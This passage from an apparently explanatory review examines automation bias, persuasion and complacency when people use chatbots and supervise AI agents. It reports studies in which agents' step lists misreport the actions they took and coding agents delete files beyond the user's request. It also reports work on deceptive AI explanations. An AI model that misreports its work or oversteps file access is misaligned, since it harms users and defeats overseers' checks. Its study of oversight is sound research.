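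Kamalı and colleagues cite research in which AI-generated contributions needed more rounds of review than human-written ones. An acceptance rate therefore leaves out much of the judging, which happens after the user accepts the output, and other people do some of it.

Keeping code doesn't prove that accepting it was right, either. A security flaw may survive for years because nobody has noticed it, and sound code may disappear because the company dropped the feature. Waiting longer gives more evidence about the code, but by then several colleagues may have approved or changed it, so the result is weaker evidence about the programmer's decision.

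### Agreement without reliance

The final text does not show why the cook kept or deleted a claim. She may have kept the correct claims because she already knew them, and deleted a false one only because the report was too long. She still gets credit for that deletion under every score in the table. Blanchard and colleagues also point out that people can reject an answer without finding a specific error.

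Reliance can also fail to show in the final text. A writer who asks a chatbot for an outline and then writes every sentence herself may have taken all her main points from it, yet the edit distance between the chatbot's output and her text will be close to its maximum. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest following a conversation turn by turn to see whether early suggestions shape later decisions. That would reveal more than the final text does, but it may not show whether a writer who follows the outline had already planned to make the same points.

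Researchers often don't need a first answer if they add a group that works without AI, as Cusacovich and colleagues did with physicians. Comparing the groups can show how much more common a mistake is among people who saw the AI's answer, but not which of them were misled by it. The comparison is therefore more useful for evaluating a chatbot than for judging any one user.

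## Whether accepting a well-argued answer is automation bias or persuasion

Unlike an engine-fire alarm, a chatbot usually gives an argument for its answer, so a user who accepts a wrong answer may have read the argument, thought about it and found it convincing.

Suppose two cooks ask a chatbot whether searing a steak seals in the juices. It says yes, because the heat forms a crust that liquid can't pass through. This is a common myth, and the crust is not watertight, but both cooks believe the answer. One stops reading at "yes" because she thinks chatbots know about cooking, while the other reads about the crust and finds the reasoning sound.

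The first cook's behavior fits the classic definition of automation bias, a shortcut that replaces seeking and processing information. The second cook processed the chatbot's reasons, so it seems more natural to say that the chatbot persuaded her. Persuasion is a change of belief or choice caused by the content of a message. But she sought no information beyond what the chatbot gave her, so the part of the definition about seeking information still applies to her.

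### A test that varies the source and the reasons

An experiment could separate automation bias from persuasion by giving everyone the same wrong answer but varying its apparent source and whether it comes with reasons. If people accept the answer more often when they think an AI produced it, they are deferring to automation. If they accept it more often when they see the reasons, the reasons are persuading them.

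The experiment also needs a group that gets no advice and a group that gets an answer that sounds expert but contains no relevant reasons. Ibrahim and colleagues describe citations, assertive phrasing and a confident tone as "expert mimicry" and warn that users may mistake polish for reliability. If the answer without relevant reasons convinces people as well as a real argument does, they are probably responding to signs of competence without weighing the reasons.

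Suppose 20% of people with no advice believe the myth about steak, and the groups with advice believe it at these invented rates.

| Apparent source | Answer alone | Answer with polished padding | Answer with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human** | 30% | 35% | 55% |
| **AI** | 40% | 45% | 65% |

The AI's full argument raises belief in the myth by 45 points, from 20% to 65%. Ten of those points come from deference to advice of any kind, since a bare answer from a human also raises belief by ten points. Another ten come from the AI label, five from polish and 20 from the reasons. Real results would rarely add up so neatly, because the same reasons may be more persuasive when they seem to come from an AI.

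If people responded to advice the same way whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human, that would rule out only that they defer more to machines than to people. In the experiment Sánchez describes, physicians did about equally badly with wrong advice from either source. They may have weighed the advice on its merits, or they may have deferred equally to AI and human experts.

### What reasons add to a bare answer

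In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) compared AI verdicts with and without explanations. The 1,192 participants rated news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), then saw an AI system's verdict and could revise their ratings. Some saw only "This is true" or "This is false", while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3, an early language model. About half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants knew the feedback came from an AI. The researchers scored the ratings against the truth.

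Wrong verdicts without reasons raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding reasons raised belief in the false headlines by a further 0.32 and lowered belief in the true ones by a further 0.72. The verdict alone therefore produced about 70% of the combined effect in both cases, which supports the deference explanation, although the reasons clearly added to the effect.

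When the AI gave no reasons, people who trusted it more moved further towards its wrong verdicts. The extra effect of giving reasons did not depend significantly on trust. We would expect this pattern if people defer to unexplained verdicts but are persuaded by reasons. However, trust was measured after the task, so the feedback may have influenced it.

The paper's best-known claim, that deceptive explanations are more convincing than honest ones, is less well supported. It is based on how much people changed their ratings, and someone who already doubts a false headline can change their rating only a little when an honest explanation confirms the doubt. The trivia items also call for caution, because one of the paper's examples treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, although flight recorders are orange.

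*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* also compared answers with and without explanations. Its 308 participants each answered eight difficult factual questions with help from Theta, a fictional language model that was right half the time. They knew the answers came from a language model, and the researchers measured accuracy. The table shows how often participants agreed with Theta.

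| What Theta provided | Theta right | Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer alone** | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| **Answer and explanation** | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| **Answer and links to sources** | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| **Answer, explanation and links** | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without links, explanations raised agreement by 11 percentage points when Theta was right and by about five when it was wrong. Participants agreed with Theta's wrong answers 78% of the time when it gave no explanation or links. Most people would have chosen the wrong answer without help, because the researchers had deliberately picked two-option questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot answered correctly. The main experiment had no unaided group, so its results can't establish how much of the 78% was deference.

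### AI labels seldom make a message more convincing

Neither experiment varied the apparent source. Researchers who have varied it have found little sign that people are more easily convinced when they think a message comes from an AI.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), people read messages about public policies. Some were told that an AI had written the message, some were told that a human had, and others saw no label. The messages shifted views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of the people who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect how far views moved. The researchers could not score these views as right or wrong because they were opinions about policy.

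Another experiment found that people rated bad reasoning much higher when they believed a human had written it. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people to rate the logic of comments on news articles. Half the comments contained a fallacy, and different groups saw different labels saying who had written them. Fallacious comments scored an average of 3.35 out of 5 with a human label, 2.53 with an AI label and 2.40 with no label. Sound comments scored about the same whatever the label. Because the researchers knew which comments were fallacious, they could tell that the human label made people worse at spotting bad reasoning. This resembles automation bias, except that people were too trusting of humans rather than of an AI.

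*How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) comes closest to the full test because it varied both the label and the advice. People rated the same AI-written advice moderately higher when it carried an expert's label than when it had no label. When all the advice carried an AI label, they found advice written by experts more readable and less misleading than advice written by AI. But these are ratings, and a person may rate advice highly without following it. The ratings also don't show whether the advice was right.

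The wider evidence on AI labels is mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes several studies in which an AI label made people think less of a message or its source, and another in which the label made little difference for messages tailored to the reader's personality.

This is evidence against a general tendency to believe whatever comes from a machine. It is weaker evidence against automation bias on tasks that people think the machine does better than they do. More people may think that about tax rules or drug doses than about immigration policy. In addition, researchers assigned the messages in these experiments, whereas someone who opens a chatbot has already decided it is worth asking.

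### When the argument changes people's minds

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested whether people change their minds because of an AI's arguments or because they defer to it. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed, then talked with a chatbot that they knew was an AI and that argued against the theory. The researchers measured participants' belief in the theory before and after the conversation, on a scale from 0 to 100, and did not score their answers for accuracy. In the first of two experiments, 1,290 people had different versions of the conversation.

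| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| **Original version, with evidence and arguments** | 10.9 points |
| **Researchers told participants that the AI would try to change their minds** | 9.1 points |
| **AI had instructions to inform instead of persuade** | 11.6 points |
| **AI wrote replies about half as long** | 13.8 points |
| **AI had instructions to persuade without evidence or reasoning** | 3.8 points |

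Only the version without evidence or reasoning was clearly less effective than the original. It is also the closest to a bare answer, because the AI still said the theory was false. The comparison is imperfect because the AI used more stories and appeals to empathy in place of the missing facts. The other changes may also have had modest effects, since the experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about six points.

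Trust in the source mattered less. Costello and colleagues combined their second experiment with two earlier ones and found that the conversation's effect grew by about two points for each step on a seven-point scale of trust in AI. But even people whose trust was one standard deviation below average lowered their belief by 10.7 points more than a comparison group who talked to the AI about something else.

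*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that an AI can also argue people into false beliefs. It cites a 2025 experiment by Boissin and colleagues in which conversations with an AI reduced conspiracy beliefs even when people thought they were talking to a human. Deference to machines does not easily explain that result.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, did not tell people whether they were chatting with an AI or a human. In conversations about British policy, AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than 56 elite debaters did, four of whom were world champions. In a separate study, an AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21.3 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 6.6 pence for professional fundraisers. Policy opinions and donations can't be scored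 as right or wrong, but the researchers did check the accuracy of the persuaders' claims.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. It then did no better than debaters who had spent hours practising against it.

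The number of claims explains the AI's lost advantage better than reduced deference to a machine does, because it also predicted which human persuaders did best. After adjusting for it, Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant difference between AI and human persuaders. Deference may still have played a part. When the AI produced 294 words in a second, some participants probably guessed that they were talking to a machine. The limits on length and speed made it seem more human, so they may have reduced that deference too.

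### Fluency, confident tone and citations as cues

People may be persuaded by content without weighing it. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three reasons why including more claims might make a message more persuasive. Each claim may add a little weight, a longer list may be more likely to include an argument that appeals to a particular person, or people may take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case. The last would be a shortcut based on the content.

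Some of their results are consistent with that shortcut. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. But people who weigh every claim carefully will also be misled if they don't know which claims are false.

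The follow-up survey gives a little evidence that the AI didn't persuade people purely because they gave the issue little thought. Psychologists expect opinions formed that way to fade faster. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to detect. The share of the effect that lasted was at least as large for the AI as for the humans, so people do not seem to have thought less when the AI persuaded them.

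A confident tone did not explain the AI's advantage. The AI used fewer intensifiers, such as "completely" and "definitely", and fewer hedges than the human persuaders did, but adjusting for these differences did not reduce its advantage. The study did not vary tone while keeping the claims the same, so confident wording may still make a wrong answer more convincing in other settings.

People can treat citations as a cue that an answer is credible or as evidence to check. In the experiment with Theta, when an answer was wrong and had no explanation, links raised people's confidence from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale, although people opened a link on only 28% of those questions. Some participants wrote that the mere presence of links made answers more credible. Yet the links also reduced agreement with wrong answers. When Theta was wrong and provided links, participants who opened one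 gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Participants chose whether to click, so this gap may partly reflect other differences between the two groups.

An explanation can also act as a cue. The same researchers watched 16 people use ChatGPT, and nine of them took its responses as a more or less faithful account of how it had reached its answers. Someone who believes this may treat any explanation as proof that the system reasoned its way to the answer, whatever the explanation contains.

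### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Some researchers argue that explanations should reduce overreliance because they give users something to check. The highlighted paths in the hard mazes had this effect. Language models' explanations also sometimes reveal that an answer is wrong. Theta wrongly answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contained a contradiction, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent.

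Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations raised belief in false headlines less when the reasons did not logically support the verdict. One sentence in the paper states the reverse, but the statistics and the conclusion both match the finding as given here. Participants must therefore have paid some attention to the reasoning.

Others argue that explanations mainly make people more likely to accept an answer, whether it is right or wrong. Both experiments also support this view, since explanations made wrong answers more convincing on average. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* suggests this happens because users without much time or knowledge have to judge an explanation by surface features such as fluency.

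These results are compatible because readers can spot some errors in the explanation but not others. A wrong path through a maze visibly crosses a wall, and anyone who divides 213 by 430 will see that Brazil has about half of the continent's people. The reasoning about steak is valid, since a watertight crust would keep the juices in. The mistake is the premise that the crust is watertight, and the cook can't discover that by rereading the explanation.

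Explanations should therefore help most when the reasoning is faulty and least when sound reasoning rests on a false claim. People often miss even visible flaws, since they accepted about 70% of self-contradictory answers. That figure comes from only three questions, and the researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, so something else about those questions may have affected the results.

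### Taking the premises on trust

The steak example also shows that persuasion and automation bias can occur together. The second cook weighs the argument carefully, but she accepts that the crust is watertight only because the chatbot stated it.

In the source-by-content test, this would appear as an interaction, in which the same reasons increase agreement more when people think they come from a knowledgeable source. People who trusted AI more changed their conspiracy beliefs more, which is consistent with this because they may have been readier to accept the chatbot's facts. But they may also have deferred to its conclusion, and the experiment can't separate the two.

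Whether the second cook shows automation bias should therefore depend on how she treated the premise. The term fits her well if she would have questioned the same claim from a neighbour, or if she could have looked it up in a minute but didn't because a chatbot had made it. If she would have believed anyone who made the argument, she was too easily persuaded, and it doesn't matter that a machine made it. To distinguish the two, an experimenter would have to ask her which claims she doubted or record which ones she looked up.

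### More checking or different arguments

The choice of term matters because the two problems call for different remedies. If people defer to AI without thinking, they need to check its answers more. Carnat recommends teaching people about AI and building in "cognitive forcing functions", features that make users think before they accept an output. Such a feature could help the cook who stopped reading at "yes", but it would do less for the one who had already thought about the crust, unless it sent her to another source.

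Telling people more about the source is unlikely to protect them from a persuasive argument. Labeling policy messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, and AI conversations about conspiracy theories kept most of their effect even when participants knew the AI would try to change their minds.

If the arguments themselves are the problem, developers need to change how models argue. They could have models make fewer claims, leave out claims they can't support, or present the best evidence on the other side. Shorter replies alone may not be enough. In the conspiracy experiment, halving the length of replies reduced the number of claims by only a third and did not weaken the effect. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI, it made two-thirds fewer claims and its effect fell by about four points. But an AI that argues less forcefully is also worse at correcting false beliefs,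 as the conspiracy conversations without evidence showed.

Developers could also show links without an explanation. In the experiment, this produced the lowest agreement with Theta's wrong answers, but it also lowered agreement with right answers compared with showing both. At the rates in the experiment, links alone would lead to more correct decisions only if the model were right less than about 57% of the time. With a model that is right 90% of the time, people would make the correct decision in about 69% of cases with links alone and 74% with links and an explanation. For that model, leaving out the explanation would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did at least about seven times as much harm as accepting a right one did good. These figures hold only if people would treat a more accurate model as they treated Theta and ordinary questions are as misleading as the ones in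 the experiment.

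## Whether complacency describes people who review AI agents

An AI agent carries out work as well as describing it. A coding agent, for example, can plan a change to a program, edit the files, run the tests and report back, so its user has a process to supervise. Human factors researchers use the term supervisory control for this arrangement, in which a machine does the work while a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes.

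The concept of complacency comes from research on people monitoring automated systems, so it may fit people who review agents better than people who read a chatbot's answers. How well it fits depends on whether they read the agent's plan before it starts, approve its steps as it works or inspect the result.

### A plant supervisor and a programmer

Suppose a supervisor at a water-treatment plant oversees a system that keeps chlorine within set limits, and a programmer asks a coding agent to add refunds to a gym's billing software.

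| | Plant supervisor | Programmer with a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| **What the person monitors** | A few readings, such as the chlorine level | A plan, commands, changed files and a final report |
| **How often** | Throughout a shift, often on a schedule | When the agent stops, or when she chooses to look |
| **Known failures** | Most of them, with alarms for the worst | Few, because each task is different |
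| **What the display shows** | The state of the water | Largely the agent's account of its own work |
| **Who chose the goal** | The plant's engineers or a regulator | The programmer, often in a sentence or two |

An agent's account of its work can be wrong, whereas a chlorine gauge shows the state of the water whatever the controller has done. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people supervise agents on everyday tasks. The most frequent error was a mismatch between the step the agent listed and the step it had taken. In a travel task, the list gave July 4th as the start date, but the screenshot showed that the agent had selected July 9th, so someone who read only the list would have missed the error.

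An agent's wrong step is also harder to interpret than a gauge in the red zone, because agents sometimes fix their own mistakes. In three of the 40 trials, people noticed that something had gone wrong in a cooking game but did not find the original error. They said they had expected the agent to correct itself later.

Failures are also harder to list in advance. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. In 76, the agent pursued the wrong goal, for example by deleting files that the user had asked it to archive. Engineers can install an alarm for a known fault such as low chlorine, but not for every way an agent might misunderstand a request to tidy a folder.

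In one respect, the programmer resembles the participants in the classic experiments more than the plant supervisor does. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that an agent's user has to pursue her own goal while overseeing the agent. Skitka's students also had to divide their attention, and complacency usually appears when people do.

Mitchell and colleagues also apply Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument about industrial automation to AI agents. She argued that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, yet the operator must still take over when it fails. Their position paper draws mostly on other people's studies, so it is better evidence that agents could plausibly cause this problem than that they already have.

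### How much monitoring would be enough

We can call someone complacent only if we know how much monitoring the situation required. If chlorine takes at least two hours to drift outside its limits, a supervisor who checks it every hour has time to act, and one who checks it once a day is complacent. A coding agent has no such rate of drift from which to work out how often to check it. A programmer who checks every step might as well do the work herself, but if she checks only at the end, an early mistake may mean redoing nearly everything.

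Zhou and colleagues treat the choice of when to check an agent's work as a scheduling problem. In their model, an agent carries out a series of steps, each with a known chance of success, and one wrong step spoils all the later ones. A user who finds a problem at a checkpoint goes back to the last step she confirmed, inspects the steps after it until she finds the error, and corrects it. The agent then redoes the work from there. The researchers work backwards from the final step to find the checkpoints that minimize the expected total time.

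A simplified example shows what the answer depends on. Suppose an agent takes ten steps and makes at most one error, which is equally likely at any step. Redoing a step takes 20 seconds and inspecting one takes 5. Without a check halfway through, an error in the first five steps means redoing five extra steps, or 100 seconds. An error in the last five means inspecting five extra steps, or 25 seconds. If *e* is the chance of an error, the halfway check saves an average of

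(*e* ÷ 2) × 100 + (*e* ÷ 2) × 25 = 62.5 × *e* seconds

A 10-second check is worthwhile when the agent's failure rate, *e*, is above 16%. A user who skips it is monitoring too little if her agent fails at 60% of such tasks, but not if it fails at 10%.

Zhou and colleagues tested their model on 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played the cooking game. Tasks took 13.5% less time with the model's checkpoints than when people confirmed only at the end (an average of 229 seconds versus 265). The checkpoints cut task time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the checkpoints.

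The time saved would probably be smaller in ordinary use. The comparison appears to cover only tasks in which the agent made an error, and extra checkpoints can only add time when the agent makes no errors. The researchers also set the error rates to resemble those of agents that completed about 30% of such tasks, so a better agent would leave less time to save.

The model counts only time, and this limitation matters more for a coding agent than for an agent filling a shopping cart. Suppose the coding agent's sixth step deletes customer records that would take three hours to restore. A ten-second check beforehand is worthwhile even if the agent picks the wrong records only once in 1,000 runs. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future systems could require confirmation of high-stakes actions no matter how accurate the agent is.

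The right amount of monitoring for a coding agent is therefore better described as a set of points at which to look than as a rate. This extends the rule for when to check a single output to a series of actions. So two programmers who spend the same time monitoring can differ in complacency if one looks before the deletion and the other after it.

### Reviewing a plan

A plan seems a good place for one of these checks, because the agent hasn't yet done anything the user would have to undo. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people review plans. In the study, 248 people used an agent for six simulated tasks. Some could edit the agent's plan, some could approve or change each step as the agent worked, some could do both, and 63 could do neither.

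The agent used GPT-3.5, now an old model, and the researchers deliberately included three tasks for which its plan was flawed. They asked participants whether they trusted the plan to lead to a correct result. The table shows the answers of the 63 people who could not change anything, and how often the agent succeeded for them.

| Task | Plan | Participants who trusted the plan | Correct results |
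|---|---|---|---|
| **Exchange currency** | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| **Pay a credit card bill** | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| **Book a television repair** | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| **Set alarms** | Sound | 94% | 95% |
| **Book flights** | Sound | 87% | 98% |
| **Plan a trip to Japan** | Sound | 81% | 6% |

On average, 86% of these participants trusted a flawed plan and 87% trusted a sound one, so their trust barely depended on the plan's quality.

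The study by He and colleagues counts trust in any flawed plan as misplaced. But the flawed plan for the credit card bill usually led to the right result, so people who trusted it usually gave the right answer to the question they had been asked. The plan for the trip was sound, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request, so even a perfect judge of plans would have been wrong about that task. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and these results show why that is risky.

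Letting people edit the plan slightly improved the currency plan but lowered the average quality of all three sound plans. Among people who did not approve individual steps, the share with correctly set alarms fell from 95% to 75% when they could edit the plan.

Complacency is a poor description of how people review an agent's plan. The agent has not started work, so there is no process to monitor. Also, 104 of the 121 participants who could edit plans did so at least once. Accepting a plan instead of working out what the task requires is closer to automation bias. But these participants may instead have been unable to tell a good plan from a bad one, which neither term describes.

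### Approving steps

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an article about its coding agent, describes the "approval fatigue" that can result, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Claude Code's users accept 93% of its permission prompts. Anthropic says they spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, so they may see many of these prompts.

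The 93% figure does not by itself show that users are fatigued. Suppose accepting 10 of every 1,000 prompts would do damage. A user who accepts 930 and rejects 70 may have rejected all ten harmful prompts or none. To detect fatigue, researchers would need to know which prompts were harmful and check whether people accepted a larger share of them as the prompts accumulated.

Approval fatigue also differs from the complacency of someone who watches a quiet system. A plant supervisor may have nothing to do for hours and then miss a changed reading because he isn't looking at the gauge. An alarm could bring his attention back to it. A programmer who gets a prompt every minute looks at the screen each time but presses "approve" without reading. Each prompt is already something like an alarm, and adding more would give her more reason to ignore them.

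The two problems may still share a cause, because a long run without trouble can teach anyone that looking is seldom worth the effort.

Reading every prompt may not be enough, however. Zhong and colleagues point out that an approval prompt shows a command but not what the command will do to the user's files. In one case they collected, an agent tried to delete a file named with a tilde (~) but deleted the user's home directory instead, because a tilde is also shorthand for that directory. A user could read such a command carefully and still approve it.

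Zhong and colleagues therefore built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user has reviewed and accepted them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and made fewer requests to the user. The system replaces many small approvals with a review of what has changed, which is closer to reading a gauge. But the results do not show how well people would review the changes, and a long list of changed files could also become tiresome.

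Asking people to approve an agent's steps can help when a step reveals the problem. When He and colleagues let people approve or change each step of an unedited plan for the Japan trip, correct results rose from 6% to 23%, because people could compare the itinerary with the request. Most of them still ended up with a wrong result, and this was the only task on which approving steps clearly improved the outcome.

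Complacency therefore describes some careless approvals, such as those of a programmer who stops reading prompts that would have shown her the mistake. Even then, the remedy is probably fewer and better prompts instead of more reminders to pay attention. The term does not fit a programmer who approves a mistake after reading a prompt that left out what she needed to know.

### How supervision changes with experience

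Some users stop approving individual steps. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it around 750 times did so in over 40%.

This looks like growing complacency, but experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions' experience. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop. Anthropic interprets this as people switching from approving each action to stepping in when something needs correcting. The Decoder, a technology news site, emphasised that the experienced users did not intervene much more often.

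The data can't show which interpretation is better. A user who approves every step can stop the agent by refusing permission, but one who has turned approvals off has to interrupt it, so some of the extra interruptions may have replaced refusals. Not all interruptions were corrections either. In a large sample, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent, 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in others the user wanted to take the next step herself. Claude, the model that runs the agent, assigned these reasons, and privacy rules prevented people from checking them by hand.

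People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start. More importantly, the study does not show how many mistakes anyone missed. A programmer who turns off approvals may be supervising the agent well if the project has good backups, but perhaps not if the agent is working on a live customer database.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so this work seldom resembled a long shift at a control panel. But the longest turns were getting longer. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. If long runs become common, the older research on long, uneventful monitoring will become more relevant.

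The agent also stopped on its own to ask for clarification, and on the most complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. A user who relies on these questions treats them as alarms. If the agent misunderstands the task and does not detect the error, it will not ask, and the user can miss the problem just as a pilot can miss a fire when the alarm fails to sound.

### People who know they have stopped checking

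Usage data do not show why people check less. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times they had accepted its output without evaluating it closely. The interviewees said they checked less when little was at stake, time was short or the AI had done well before. One described checking the AI's work at first, then deciding to leave it alone once it was clearly doing a good job.

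According to the paper's abstract, people recognised these lapses only in retrospect, but the interviews are more mixed. One interviewee knew at the time that they weren't checking and that this was not good, and called it a problem of discipline rather than awareness. Another said being busy could make it hard to notice the lapse. A third started checking again after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

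Neither "bias" nor inattention is a good description of people who knowingly stopped checking. Someone who skips a check on unimportant work may have judged correctly that it was not worth doing, in which case they made no error of judgment. But the interviewee with the discipline problem thought more checking was needed and did not do it, which is closer to what philosophers call weakness of will. The definition of complacency covers this case because it does not depend on whether people are aware of their behavior, but the usual explanation, that people miss failures because their attention is divided, does not account for it.

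Twelve people's recollections can't show how common deliberate neglect is, but they do show that researchers shouldn't assume every missed check was an oversight.

### Inspecting finished work

Dissanayake and colleagues then ran an experiment with 36 people who had at least basic Python programming skills. Each participant used a coding agent to write six small functions. The agent's first attempt was correct for two of them. For another two, the code had a silent defect, meaning it broke a requirement but still passed the built-in checks. For the remaining two, the code had a visible defect, meaning it failed the checks and included a comment explaining the problem.

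One task was to work out what each member owed from a list of charges and refunds. The silent defect made the program ignore refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this. A participant could find it by reading the code, or by testing a charge with an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero.

Participants could inspect, run and edit the code and question the agent. According to the instructions, the built-in checks covered only basic functionality, but participants had to pass them before they could hand in their work. The table shows what happened in the 71 tasks with a silent defect and a usable result.

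| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| **Made no check beyond the required one** | 6 |
| **Made only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example** | 23 |
| **Tested a relevant risk, but not the one that mattered** | 5 |
| **Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it** | 5 |
| **Recognised the defect but did not fix it** | 4 |
| **Fixed the defect** | 28 |

Participants therefore fixed 39% of the silent defects and noticed about 45%. Dissanayake and colleagues say that people readily identified the visible failures, but they give no comparable rate. A high rate would be weak evidence of vigilance, because the built-in checks flagged these failures and nobody could submit the work until the checks passed.

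Only six of the 43 unfixed defects fit the plainest form of complacency, in which people hardly check at all. The 23 tasks with generic checks are harder to classify because those participants did monitor the agent, and some may have put a good deal of effort into it, but their checks could not have revealed the defect. Asking the agent to check its own code also counted as generic unless the participant said what to look for. In the other 14 tasks, participants checked something relevant but needed a better test, misinterpreted what they found or failed to repair the defect.

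Skill seems to have mattered. The six beginners fixed 17% of their silent defects, the 23 intermediate programmers 39% and the seven advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Beginners may monitor as much as experts but find fewer defects because they do not know what could go wrong.

### Feeling confident and feeling thorough

Participants were often confident in code that still had defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks with an unfixed defect (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Halfway through the session, the researchers showed them how their first three programs had performed. In the second half, their average confidence was still 3.94 for programs with an unfixed silent defect, compared with 4.22 for those they had repaired.

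In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants' sense of how thoroughly they had checked was more informative than their confidence. They rated their thoroughness 4.14 out of 5 on average when they fixed a silent defect and 3.49 when they did not. The sixteen people who fixed only one of the two silent defects rated themselves, on average, almost a full point more thorough on the one they fixed. These results suggest that people had some idea of how hard they had checked but were poor at judging whether that was enough, which is slightly different from the gap the paper describes between feeling vigilant and being vigilant.

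Tasks with a repaired silent defect took an average of 10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8 minutes for the others. Some of the extra time must have gone to the repair itself, not to checking. Participants who fixed a defect also spent more of their time not typing, 62% compared with 43%. They may have been reading or thinking, but the logs don't show whether they were. An employer who measured supervision by counting keystrokes could therefore underestimate how carefully some people review.

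Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first half and 51% in the second. They did some additional check on about 91% of tasks in both halves. More of the later checks addressed the task's requirements, though that change was not statistically significant by itself. The improvement may therefore have come from better checks rather than more of them. Practice could also have helped, and participants who had just learned of their failures had good reason to suspect a trap.

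A visible failure may also have made people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the task right after a visible failure, but one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This resembles the older finding that reliable automation encourages complacency, but the one-of-11 figure comes from only six people. Participants who saw the visible failure before the silent defect did no better overall than those who saw it afterwards.

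The 39% rate is not an estimate of how many defects programmers miss at work. It varied widely by defect, and participants fixed nine of 12 in the billing program but only one of 12 in a program that merged overlapping gym classes. One participant said that the tasks felt unimportant and that they would have checked serious work more. Nobody wrote the programs without an agent, so the experiment does not show whether people would have made fewer mistakes alone.

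Complacency is the right word when someone reviewing finished work knows what to check and does not check it. It probably describes some of these participants, but "monitored too little" describes many of the others poorly. As with missing safeguards in code, it is more useful to say which requirement they did not test. For example, a programmer who wants to know whether refunds work has to test a refund, and she cannot find out by rerunning the supplied example, however many times she does it.

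## Whether overreliance can exist where there is no right answer

A programmer can test whether refund code works, but someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave his partner has no comparable test. If overreliance means accepting wrong output, it isn't obvious that he can overrely on the chatbot's answer.

### Three tasks without an answer key

Suppose three people ask a chatbot for help and do what it suggests. One wants help writing an opinion piece on whether social media is good for society. Another asks whether to leave his partner. The third, a student, asks about an old moral dilemma: is it right to push a stranger off a bridge into the path of a runaway trolley that will otherwise kill five people?

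Researchers who define overreliance as accepting wrong output can't say whether any of these people overrelied. The opinion piece may contain a false statistic, which the researchers could count as wrong output, but its conclusion is a judgment on which well-informed people differ. The man who leaves his partner will never see the life he would have had if he had stayed. Some philosophers believe the trolley dilemma has a right answer, but they don't agree on what it is, so an experimenter can't mark the student's judgment right or wrong.

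The other half of the common definition, delegating a decision when one should not, doesn't specify which decisions these three people should have made themselves. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that overreliance is harder to detect in life choices, creative decisions and ethical judgments, but may matter more there because uncritical agreement can affect a person's wellbeing, identity and autonomy.

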